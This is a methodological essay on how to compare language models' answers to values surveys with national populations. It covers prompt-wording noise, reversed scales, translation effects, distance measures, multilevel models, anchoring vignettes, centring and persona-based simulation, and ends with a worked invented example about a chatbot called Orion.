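Libovický's sampling results show that the way a model produces its text can also change the distances. Such a change can alter a ranking only if it affects some countries more than others.

### Option A

An older study shows a clear case of tilt that looks like blur. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-4. The US Census Bureau uses this survey to collect facts about people, such as whether they have health insurance. The study measured the probability each model gave to the answer letters (A, B and so on), the usual method at the time.

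All the models were biased towards or against the letter A, and the small ones were especially biased towards it. In the paper's example, a model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past year. It gives A a probability of 82% when A means yes and 80% when A means no.

To cancel this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. After averaging, models that had only learned to predict text gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question. Models with further training to follow instructions varied more, but their answers were still closer to random choice than to those of the American population. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to random choice on only six of the 25 questions.

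A model that chooses answers at random will be closest to the country whose population is most evenly divided among the options. On the homosexuality question, which has ten options, such a model would have a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.63 with the United States and 0.50 with Germany, because Americans are more divided. It would therefore seem to reflect American values, even though its answers don't depend on the question.

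Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, on the Pew and World Values Survey questions Durmus and colleagues had used, models seemed more similar to a country's people the more evenly those people divided among the options. Earlier work had found that models without instruction training most resembled Americans who were poorer, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. A simple explanation is that these groups had the most evenly spread answers of the income, political and religious groups.

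Near-random answers are no longer typical. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to write out their answers, and repeated each prompt up to 12 times with different settings. On average, 87% of the replies to a prompt matched the most common one, ranging from 76% for Llama 3.1 to 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a model can give the same answer repeatedly in one format and a different answer in another, as Khan and colleagues' models did when the options appeared in reverse order.

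### Thirty ways of asking ten questions

In 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China. They drew the map from 88 countries with complete data. To test the effect of wording, they used 30 prompts, ten in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). The ten prompts in each tone described the respondent differently, for example as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They also repeated one neutral prompt ten times to measure random variation.

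For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of the model's answers across repetitions plus their standard deviation across prompts. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the signal, which happened in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs (42%) for which the ratio could be calculated. The median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56.

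The "signal" in the denominator, however, is the standard deviation between the twelve models' average answers, not between countries. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, even slight noise would produce an enormous ratio, although the models might all be far from Jordan. The 42% therefore shows that a single run often can't distinguish one model from the rest. It doesn't show whether a single run can tell if a model is closer to Finland or Jordan. To test that, the researchers would have had to divide by the spread between countries, as Khan and colleagues did.

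The ratio is also deliberately strict because it adds the two standard deviations. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Two standard deviations of 0.6 then give 0.85 instead of 1.2, so some of the 49 pairs would fall below the threshold.

Even so, the variation can be large. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 alternative prompts differently from the reference prompt. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points, close to the 1.4-point gap between the American and German averages. Larger or more expensive models weren't always more reliable. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

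Changing the tone of the prompts moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral prompts. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by no more than 0.11. On average across the models, the friendly and combative tones both shifted answers towards self-expression and secular values, so tone biases the result as well as adding noise. A researcher who used only friendly prompts would tend to find models slightly closer to northern Europe.

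Yet the Western lean doesn't depend on a friendly or combative tone. Under the neutral prompts, all ten models with a position on the map were in its self-expression half, including those from China. Nguyen and Ahmad's results therefore cast much more doubt on the models' precise coordinates, and so on which country is nearest, than on the general direction of the lean. They asked everything in English, so their study can't show whether that direction would be the same in other languages.

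### Questions a model won't answer

Two of the twelve models had no position on the map because each refused to answer at least one question. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. AceGPT-7B, whose developers trained it for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one on national pride.

A researcher can still calculate a score without the refused questions, but leaving them out is another source of bias. Countries differ more about sexuality than about most other subjects, so omitting questions about it can make a model look closer to conservative countries than it otherwise would. Rewording a question to get an answer can add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the official wording, and that version was the noisiest of the ten questions. When they went back to asking how important God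 is, the question's median noise-to-signal ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

The language of the prompt also affects how often a model answers. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, when asked to answer from the perspective of a human, GPT-4 gave a usable reply 91% of the time in English but only 36% in Persian. Comparing its average scores in the two languages without checking this would partly mean comparing different sets of questions. Several newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, replied almost every time.

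Default answers depend on whether the prompt tells the model to answer as a human. Without that instruction, GPT-4 sometimes called leisure time "very important" and sometimes said it was "not at all important" because, as an artificial intelligence, it didn't need any. An average of such replies doesn't describe a human view or a machine's. The researchers dropped all the prompts without this instruction from their main analysis.

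### A scale read backwards

Wang found a stronger format effect in the simulations of European Social Survey respondents. Human respondents see a card that explains the answer options in words, but for most questions Wang's models were given only a range of numbers, such as "Scale: 1-5". On 13 of the 42 questions the scale is reversed, so a low number means strong agreement or a high amount.

The main model, Qwen 2.5-7B, ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, ten of which were among the 13 with reversed numbers. The correlation between the model's country averages and the real ones was most negative, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. A model that knew nothing about the countries would be unlikely to produce such a strong negative correlation. More likely, the model had a fair idea of which countries were more tolerant and gave them high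 numbers, which mean intolerance on this scale.

To test this, Wang took 22 of the questions and varied whether the prompt named the respondent's country and whether it said in words what the two ends of the scale meant. When the scale had only numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary questions but made it worse on reversed ones. When the ends were labelled, naming the country improved the ranking on all the ordinary questions and eight of the ten reversed questions in the main analysis, and the gap between the two kinds of question disappeared. The second model, Llama 3.1-8B, showed nearly the same effect.

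Across the 22 questions, the median correlation with the real country averages was 0.65 when the answer scale had labelled ends and 0.32 when it had only numbers. The model, respondents and questions were the same in both runs. A study that omitted the labels could therefore have greatly underestimated how much information about Europe the model contained.

Wang's models were small and always answered as an assigned profile, so this experiment doesn't show how often larger models misread a scale when they answer without one. A model that misread the scale would seem close to countries whose people hold the opposite view, and repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the mistake. The risk is smaller for the cultural map's questions about homosexuality and abortion, because their wording specifies which end of the scale means "never justifiable".

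### Asking in other languages

People around the world use these models in their own languages, so a lean that appeared only in English would be of limited interest. Liu and colleagues found that using a country's language usually brought the answers closer to its population's, but the GlobalOpinionQA researchers found no such benefit from translating the questions. Three other studies differ in what they asked the models and in whether people had answered the same questions.

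| | Languages | Models | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rystrøm and colleagues | 4 | 6, from Google and OpenAI | The researchers' own prompts, translated by a model and checked by hand |
| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | 11 | 10, from seven companies | Official translations where available, reworded as prompts and checked by native speakers |
| Vicario and colleagues | Those used in the surveys | GPT-4o mini | Official questionnaires word for word, with translated instructions |

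In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked a model in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten randomly chosen people about a topic. The prompts didn't mention a country or ask for the model's own opinion. Another model then counted the replies for and against, and the researchers correlated the shares in favour with those in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

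The results depended heavily on the language. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese. Greater skill in a language didn't reliably bring a model closer to local values. Google's Gemma models matched local values better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models did so only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative.

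Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency across different wordings of the same questions was a better predictor. Noise in the answers would produce this result. If a model's repeated answers correlate at only 0.3, its expected correlation with a country is at most the square root of 0.3, or 0.55, even if its underlying pattern of views is identical to that country's. The highest scores in the study were around 0.4. Some of the apparent distance between these models and speakers of the four languages is therefore noise, which lowers a model's expected correlation with every country by the same proportion.

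The ten-model study compared asking in a country's language with asking in English for the view of someone of that nationality, such as a Turkish person. Naming the nationality brought answers closer to the country's averages than changing the language did. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the nationality in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers kept a bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Since Japan is among them, the bias is not simply Western. The models were fairly neutral on most topics and took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance, so a country could be close to them because its averages are moderate.

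Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, followed the original surveys most closely. They asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions about whether something can be justified, ten times each, in every language that interviewers had used. The answers differed by language, but the differences didn't follow language families.

The results differed greatly by subject. On cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar offences, the model answered close to "never justifiable" in nearly every language, and was stricter than people almost everywhere. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around Western levels of acceptance whatever the language. (One passage in the paper describes these answers as more restrictive than opinion outside the West, which seems to be a slip, since acceptance is higher in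 Western countries.) On political violence, the model's answers varied more between languages than people's answers vary between countries. An average over all 13 questions would mix subjects on which the model is stricter than nearly everyone with subjects on which it is more permissive than most non-Western populations.

Liu and colleagues used official questionnaires, whereas the GlobalOpinionQA questions had come from a model's own translations, but this difference may not explain the improvement they found. They also tested newer models and used a different score. Vicario and colleagues used the official wording too, and their model still matched Western countries best. No study here tested the same model on both an official and an unofficial translation of the same questions, which would be the direct test.

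### Twelve countries with the same answer

Even a perfectly translated prompt can't represent a single country when several countries share its language. Interviewers used only Spanish in 12 of the countries and territories that Vicario and colleagues covered, from Mexico to Argentina. The model has one set of Spanish answers, so all 12 receive the same score. If the model then appears closer to Uruguay than to Guatemala, the difference comes entirely from how Uruguayans and Guatemalans answered. Rystrøm and colleagues had the same problem with Portuguese, which they had to use for both Portugal and Brazil.

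Surveys in many countries also use several languages. Vicario and colleagues weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews in each language, which is sensible but can blur differences between countries. In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English, so the model's "Kenyan" position is mostly its English answer, as is its American one. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the question comes from an American or from a Kenyan who chose to be interviewed in English.

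The official versions of a question can also differ in meaning between languages. The ten-model study found that the World Values Survey item on "having casual sex" asks in German about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while in Arabic it asks about sex outside a formal or marital relationship. If a model's answers are less accepting in Arabic than in English, the gap may reflect the values of Arabic speakers or just the difference between the questions.

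## How to design a comparison that supports its claim

A researcher starting to test a model can't reword a survey that has already been conducted, but most other design choices are still open. The right choices depend on whether the claim is about countries or about people.

### For a claim about countries

A model's distance from a country depends on which way the model leans and on how much its answers vary. A researcher who collects the model's full answer distribution can report the two separately. One version of the Wasserstein distance, which squares the distances that answers have to move, splits into three parts:

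$$W^2 = (\bar m-\bar h)^2 + (s_m-s_h)^2 + 2\,s_m s_h\,(1-\rho)$$

Here $\bar m$ and $s_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's answers, and $\bar h$ and $s_h$ are those of the country's. To get $\rho$, line up each set of answers from lowest to highest and correlate the two. The three terms measure the difference in average, in spread and in shape. On the homosexuality question they come out like this:

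| Compared with Germany | Average | Spread | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 1.85 | 0.11 | 2.05 | 4.01 |
| A model that always answers 8 | 0.02 | 9.46 | 0 | 9.48 |

The model's average almost exactly matches the German average, but because its answers never vary, the model is more than twice as far from the Germans as the Americans are.

Readers can use the American row to judge how large the 9.48 is. Any study can report the distances between countries alongside the model's distances. Libovický does this with squared differences, which range from 0.009 between the United States and Britain to 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

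It also helps to compare the model with a much simpler baseline. For persona prompting, Wang's average of neighbouring countries is a good choice, and geographic distance or world region is an even cruder one. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared all 903 pairs of 43 countries in the World Values Survey. The difference between two countries' answers had a correlation of 0.25 with the distance between them and 0.28 with being in different world regions. If the differences a model shows between countries match the survey only that well, geography alone would do about as well. For default answers, the simple baseline is the world average that Liu and colleagues used, treated as the answers of an imaginary respondent.

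The last requirement is a margin of error that covers the model as well as the survey. If a researcher asks a question in $k$ different wordings, $n$ times each, the variance of the model's average answer is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar m) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{k\,n}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between repetitions of the same wording. Repetition reduces only the second term. Suppose wording matters as much as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on homosexuality in Nguyen and Ahmad's test, where the standard deviation was 1.23. Thirty wordings then give a standard error of 0.22, about three times that of the American survey average. One wording asked a thousand times leaves it at 1.23 or slightly more.

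If this model's average answer is 7.5, it seems closer to the German average (7.9) than to the American one (6.5), but it is only 0.3 above the midpoint of 7.2. That distance is not much more than one standard error. It would take 70 to 80 question wordings for that distance to equal two standard errors.

With many questions, the easiest method is a bootstrap. The researcher resamples, with replacement, the respondents in each country's file and the model's wordings and repetitions, then ranks the countries again. After a thousand rounds, the share in which Germany comes first shows how secure its first place is. Resampling the questions as well shows whether the ranking depends on a few of them. A bootstrap doesn't account for changes to the model, so researchers should report the date of testing. Nguyen and Ahmad report theirs because companies can update a hosted model without telling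 anyone.

### For a claim about people

Claims about people need individual records, such as the European Social Survey file that Wightman and colleagues used. The researcher calculates each respondent's agreement with the model, then fits a multilevel model to the scores:

$$G_{ic} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1ic} + \dots + \beta_K x_{Kic} + u_c + e_{ic}$$

- $G_{ic}$ is the agreement score of person $i$ in country $c$.
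- $\beta_0$ is the expected score in an average country for someone whose characteristics are all zero on the scales used.
- $x_{1ic}$ to $x_{Kic}$ are personal characteristics, such as years of education. Each $\beta$ is the difference in agreement that goes with one more unit of a characteristic, among people who are alike in the others and live in the same country.
- $u_c$ is how far the whole country lies above or below what its people's characteristics predict.
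- $e_{ic}$ is whatever is left, which belongs to the individual.

Researchers usually assume that $u_c$ and $e_{ic}$ follow bell curves around zero, with variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Fitting the model first without personal characteristics and then with them helps separate their effect from that of country. Suppose that without them $\tau^2$ is 0.0008 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.0032, so 20% of the total variance is between countries, and that adding education, income and religion lowers $\tau^2$ to 0.0006. A quarter of the variation between countries then reflects differences in who lives there, at least as far as these characteristics capture them, and three quarters remains.

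The same approach can settle the question about internet use that national averages left open. The researcher replaces a person's internet use, $x_{ic}$, with two terms:

$$\beta_W\,(x_{ic}-\bar x_c) + \beta_B\,\bar x_c$$

$\beta_W$ measures how agreement with the model varies with use among people in the same country, and $\beta_B$ measures how it varies with average use across countries. If $\beta_B$ is positive and $\beta_W$ is zero, people in well-connected countries agree more with the model, but heavy users agree with it no more than their offline compatriots do.

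A file with 50,000 respondents may still cover only 30 countries, so estimates of $\beta_B$ are much less certain than estimates of $\beta_W$. The standard errors can also mislead, because every respondent's score uses the same answers from the language model. One fluke answer affects all 50,000 scores, and adding respondents can't average it out. The remedy is to recalculate the scores with resampled model answers and refit the multilevel model each time.

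### Anchoring vignettes

None of this helps if respondents mean different things by the same rating. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) measured that difference in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* by having people rate invented characters as well as themselves. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from 1 (none) to 5 (unlimited). They then did the same for characters who lacked clean drinking water, including Imelda, who is collecting signatures on a petition, and Moses, who can't vote and "suffers in silence".

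Moses's situation is the same whoever rates him, so if two people give him different ratings, they are probably using the scale differently. The researcher replaces each person's self-rating with its position relative to the ratings that person gave the characters. With Moses and Imelda, the position is 1 for a self-rating below Moses's rating, 2 for one equal to it, 3 for one between Moses's and Imelda's, 4 for one equal to Imelda's and 5 for one above hers.

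| | Rating of Moses | Rating of Imelda | Self-rating | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Respondent 1 chose the higher number but feels no more powerful than Moses. Respondent 2 does.

King and colleagues tried this in 2002 on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Mexicans reported less say in government than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes. There is no independent measure of political influence to check this result against, but there is one for eyesight. According to Harvard University's *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), an eye chart showed that Slovaks saw better than Chinese people, self-ratings showed the opposite, and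 correcting the self-ratings with vignettes restored the right order.

The method assumes that people rate themselves and the characters by the same standard, and that everyone understands a character's situation the same way. Tests of health vignettes in several countries have found encouraging evidence for the first assumption, but also substantial differences in how people understood the characters.

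The vignettes also take up interview time. King and colleagues usually use five to seven per question, although a statistical version of the method works when each respondent rates only some of them. Four vignettes, each put to a quarter of the sample, add about as much time as one extra question. The bigger obstacle for research on language models is that the human survey must include the vignettes from the start.

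Some political surveys include anchoring vignettes, which describe invented people for respondents to rate. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* (2023) uses vignettes from nine European countries to check whether people mean the same thing when they place themselves on the left or right. A language model could rate the same characters, and the researcher could then recode its self-placement by the same rule used for people. But the correction would fail if the model placed an invented voter on the right yet still always placed itself at the midpoint, as it may.

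### Centring

Centring, or subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, needs no extra questions. Here are three invented respondents who rated how important four things are to them, from 1 to 6:

| | Tradition | Helping others | Pleasure | Success | Own mean | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Boris | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
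| Clara | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |

Anna uses the scale literally. Boris feels exactly as she does but habitually rates everything a point too high, so centring correctly makes his answers the same as hers. Clara gives the same ratings as Boris, but she uses the scale literally. All four things matter more to her than to Anna, and centring erases that difference. No calculation on these ratings could tell Boris and Clara apart. A language model that answered 5, 4, 4 and 3 would differ from Clara by a point on every question before centring and agree with her perfectly afterwards.

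Many people may be like Clara. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed 54,673 respondents to the 2012 European Social Survey. People with higher average ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). Borg and Bardi suggest that such people are more guided by values in general. However, Boris would also agree too readily that he feels positive about himself, so a habit of agreeing could explain some of that correlation. People with higher average ratings also rated their health as better, on a question that doesn't ask for agreement, but the correlation was only 0.14.

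Centred ratings always add up to zero, so raising one lowers the others. In the same data, the correlation between valuing tradition and good health went from −0.10 to −0.22 after centring. *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the VOC Study* gives the rule of thumb that centring suits sets of more than ten traits with correlations below 0.30. The European Social Survey is borderline, with ten values and an average correlation of 0.27.

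Centring is right for a claim about priorities, such as "the model, like most Poles, rates tradition above success", but it removes information needed for a claim about how much tradition matters.

### Official translations and invariance tests

When a study uses several languages, the model should get the questions that the respondents heard. National teams translate the European Social Survey with the help of notes, which GESIS's *Human Values Scale (ESS)* reproduces. According to one note, a person who likes to "spoil" himself or herself enjoys a treat, and translators should avoid a strongly negative sense of self-indulgence. A new translation by a language model could easily miss this distinction.

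Official survey questions were written for people, and models refuse to answer some of them. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" to reduce refusals and dropped questions that were missing from at least one language version. Both changes make the test less like the original survey. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey's own language versions and repeats the analysis with the International Social Survey Programme, which guards against results that depend on one questionnaire.

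Changing the language and the country together also leaves it unclear which of them affected the answers. Eriksson and colleagues found that models' estimates varied too little between societies, and that asking in local languages removed between 22% and 69% of this shortfall. To see whether the extra variation was accurate, they paired each of four societies with each of four languages. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were especially useful because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

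After collecting the human data, the researcher tests for measurement invariance by fitting the same statistical model in every country, forcing the loadings to be equal across countries, and checking whether the fit gets clearly worse. The researcher then does the same with the intercepts. If only a few intercepts differ, the researcher can let those vary and compare countries using the rest.

Sokolov's *Comparability of Formative Measures* (2021) tested World Values Survey questions about what democracy means, using data from about 90,000 people in 60 countries. The questions on liberal ideas of democracy passed the configural test and part of the metric test but failed the scalar test. Those on authoritarian ideas failed even the configural test. Alignment, the more tolerant method, could still recover the country averages for liberal ideas quite precisely. On this evidence, a researcher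 could compare a model with countries on liberal ideas but should leave out the authoritarian scale.

The test limits which comparisons a researcher can make, because it needs several questions about each attitude and may rule out the countries the researcher wants to study. Passing it doesn't prove that a comparison is valid either, as Bratt found with trust data when the interviewing method changed. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that these tests are rarely appropriate for comparative psychology.

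### Whether a country has one pattern to match

Even when answers are comparable, people in a country may not share a single view. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory to find out whether a group shares one set of answers and, if so, what that set is. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to World Values Survey data from ten countries, using questions from 12 subject areas.

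They start by correlating every respondent's answers with every other respondent's, which gives a table of who answers like whom. Then they look for the one pattern that accounts for as much of the table as possible. The share it accounts for is

$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_N}$$

where the $\lambda$s are the table's eigenvalues, which measure the strength of each separate pattern, from the strongest down. Each person $i$ gets a weight, $c_i$, for how closely he or she follows the main pattern. The group's consensus answer to question $q$ is the weighted average of the individual answers $r_{iq}$:

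$$\tilde y_q = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,r_{iq}}{\sum_i c_i}$$

If the first eigenvalue is not much larger than the second, the country has no single pattern, and a researcher should compare the model with groups within the country. In their main results, Pothugunta and Lalor report the difference between the models' $VE$ and the people's, but not how the two eigenvalues compare in each country.

Their formula can also miss an even split in opinion. If half the people in a country answer four questions 1, 1, 10, 10 and the other half answer 10, 10, 1, 1, any two people's answers have a correlation of either 1 or −1, so a single pattern accounts for the whole table and $VE$ is 100%. The two halves have opposite signs on that pattern, but the formula for the weights drops the signs. Everyone gets the same weight, and the "consensus" is 5.5 on every question, which nobody answered. Checking the signs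 first would catch this.

Pothugunta and Lalor had ten models answer as someone from each country, with six prompts each, so these are not the models' default answers. The models agreed with one another more than people did on corruption, religion, and science and technology. Their consensus matched the human consensus on 80% to 100% of the questions about corruption and religion, but on less than half of those about science and technology.

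Some of that extra agreement may come from the choice of models, since five of the ten are from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models did badly on "happiness and well-being" in the five less ethnically diverse countries, but the questions listed under that heading are about how often a family went without food, medicine or shelter. A mismatch there has more to do with living conditions than with values.

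### Simulating a population is a different aim

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Axel Abels and colleagues want a language model to reproduce a population's answers. They turn each World Values Survey respondent's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into a written persona, then have the model answer other questions as that person. They average the answers of many such personas to predict the country's.

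They tested 12 models on 35 questions in ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the map. The personas brought the predicted averages closer to the real ones for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains in countries such as Ghana. Once a persona described someone's values, adding the country's name helped only modestly. In Wang's experiment, where the profiles contained no such values, the name accounted for nearly all of the effect.

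The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads them out but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the probability $p_k$ of each option $r_k$ like this:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, and they choose $\beta$ so that the average returns to where it was. An invented example on a five-point scale, with $T = 2$, shows both steps:

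| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1% | 4% | 15% | 70% | 10% | 3.84 | 0.47 |
| Higher temperature only | 5% | 11% | 21% | 45% | 17% | 3.58 | 1.13 |
| With the average restored | 3% | 7% | 18% | 49% | 24% | 3.84 | 0.91 |

The correction made the simulated distributions much more like the human ones. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues call this distributional validity. They distinguish it from predictive validity, which is accuracy about particular people and which Abels and colleagues don't claim.

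A good simulation also doesn't show whose answers the model gives by default, because the personas contain real people's values and the correction uses human answers to set the temperature. In a study of default answers, the 70% on a single option is part of the finding, and correcting it would hide how concentrated the model's answers are.

### One headline, rewritten

Suppose a newspaper reports that Orion, an invented chatbot, "shares the values of Danes". The study behind the story put 60 survey questions to Orion in English, in 40 wordings that named no country, and compared its average answers with those of 50 countries. Denmark was closest, but it came first in only 45% of the bootstrap rounds, and Sweden or the Netherlands came first in nearly all the others. The distance between Orion and Denmark was about the same as that between Spain and Denmark. An imaginary respondent who always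 gave the world average would have been closest to Chile. With averages only, the strongest sentence is:

> When asked in English, Orion gives answers that are closer on average to those of Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands than to those of 47 other countries. However, its answers are still about as far from Denmark's as Spain's are.

The study then gets the individual records. Danes and Swedes now have the highest average agreement with Orion, and the Netherlands drops out because the Dutch disagree more among themselves. Average agreement is 0.70 among Danes and 0.64 among Romanians, with a standard deviation of 0.06 within each country, so a randomly chosen Dane agrees more than a randomly chosen Romanian in about 76% of pairs. In a multilevel model with age, education, income and religion, the gap shrinks only to 0.05. The sentence can now be about people:

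> On average, Danes and Swedes agree with Orion's answers more than people in 48 other countries do. A Dane agrees more than a Romanian about three times out of four, and most of the gap remains when we compare people of the same age, education, income and religion.
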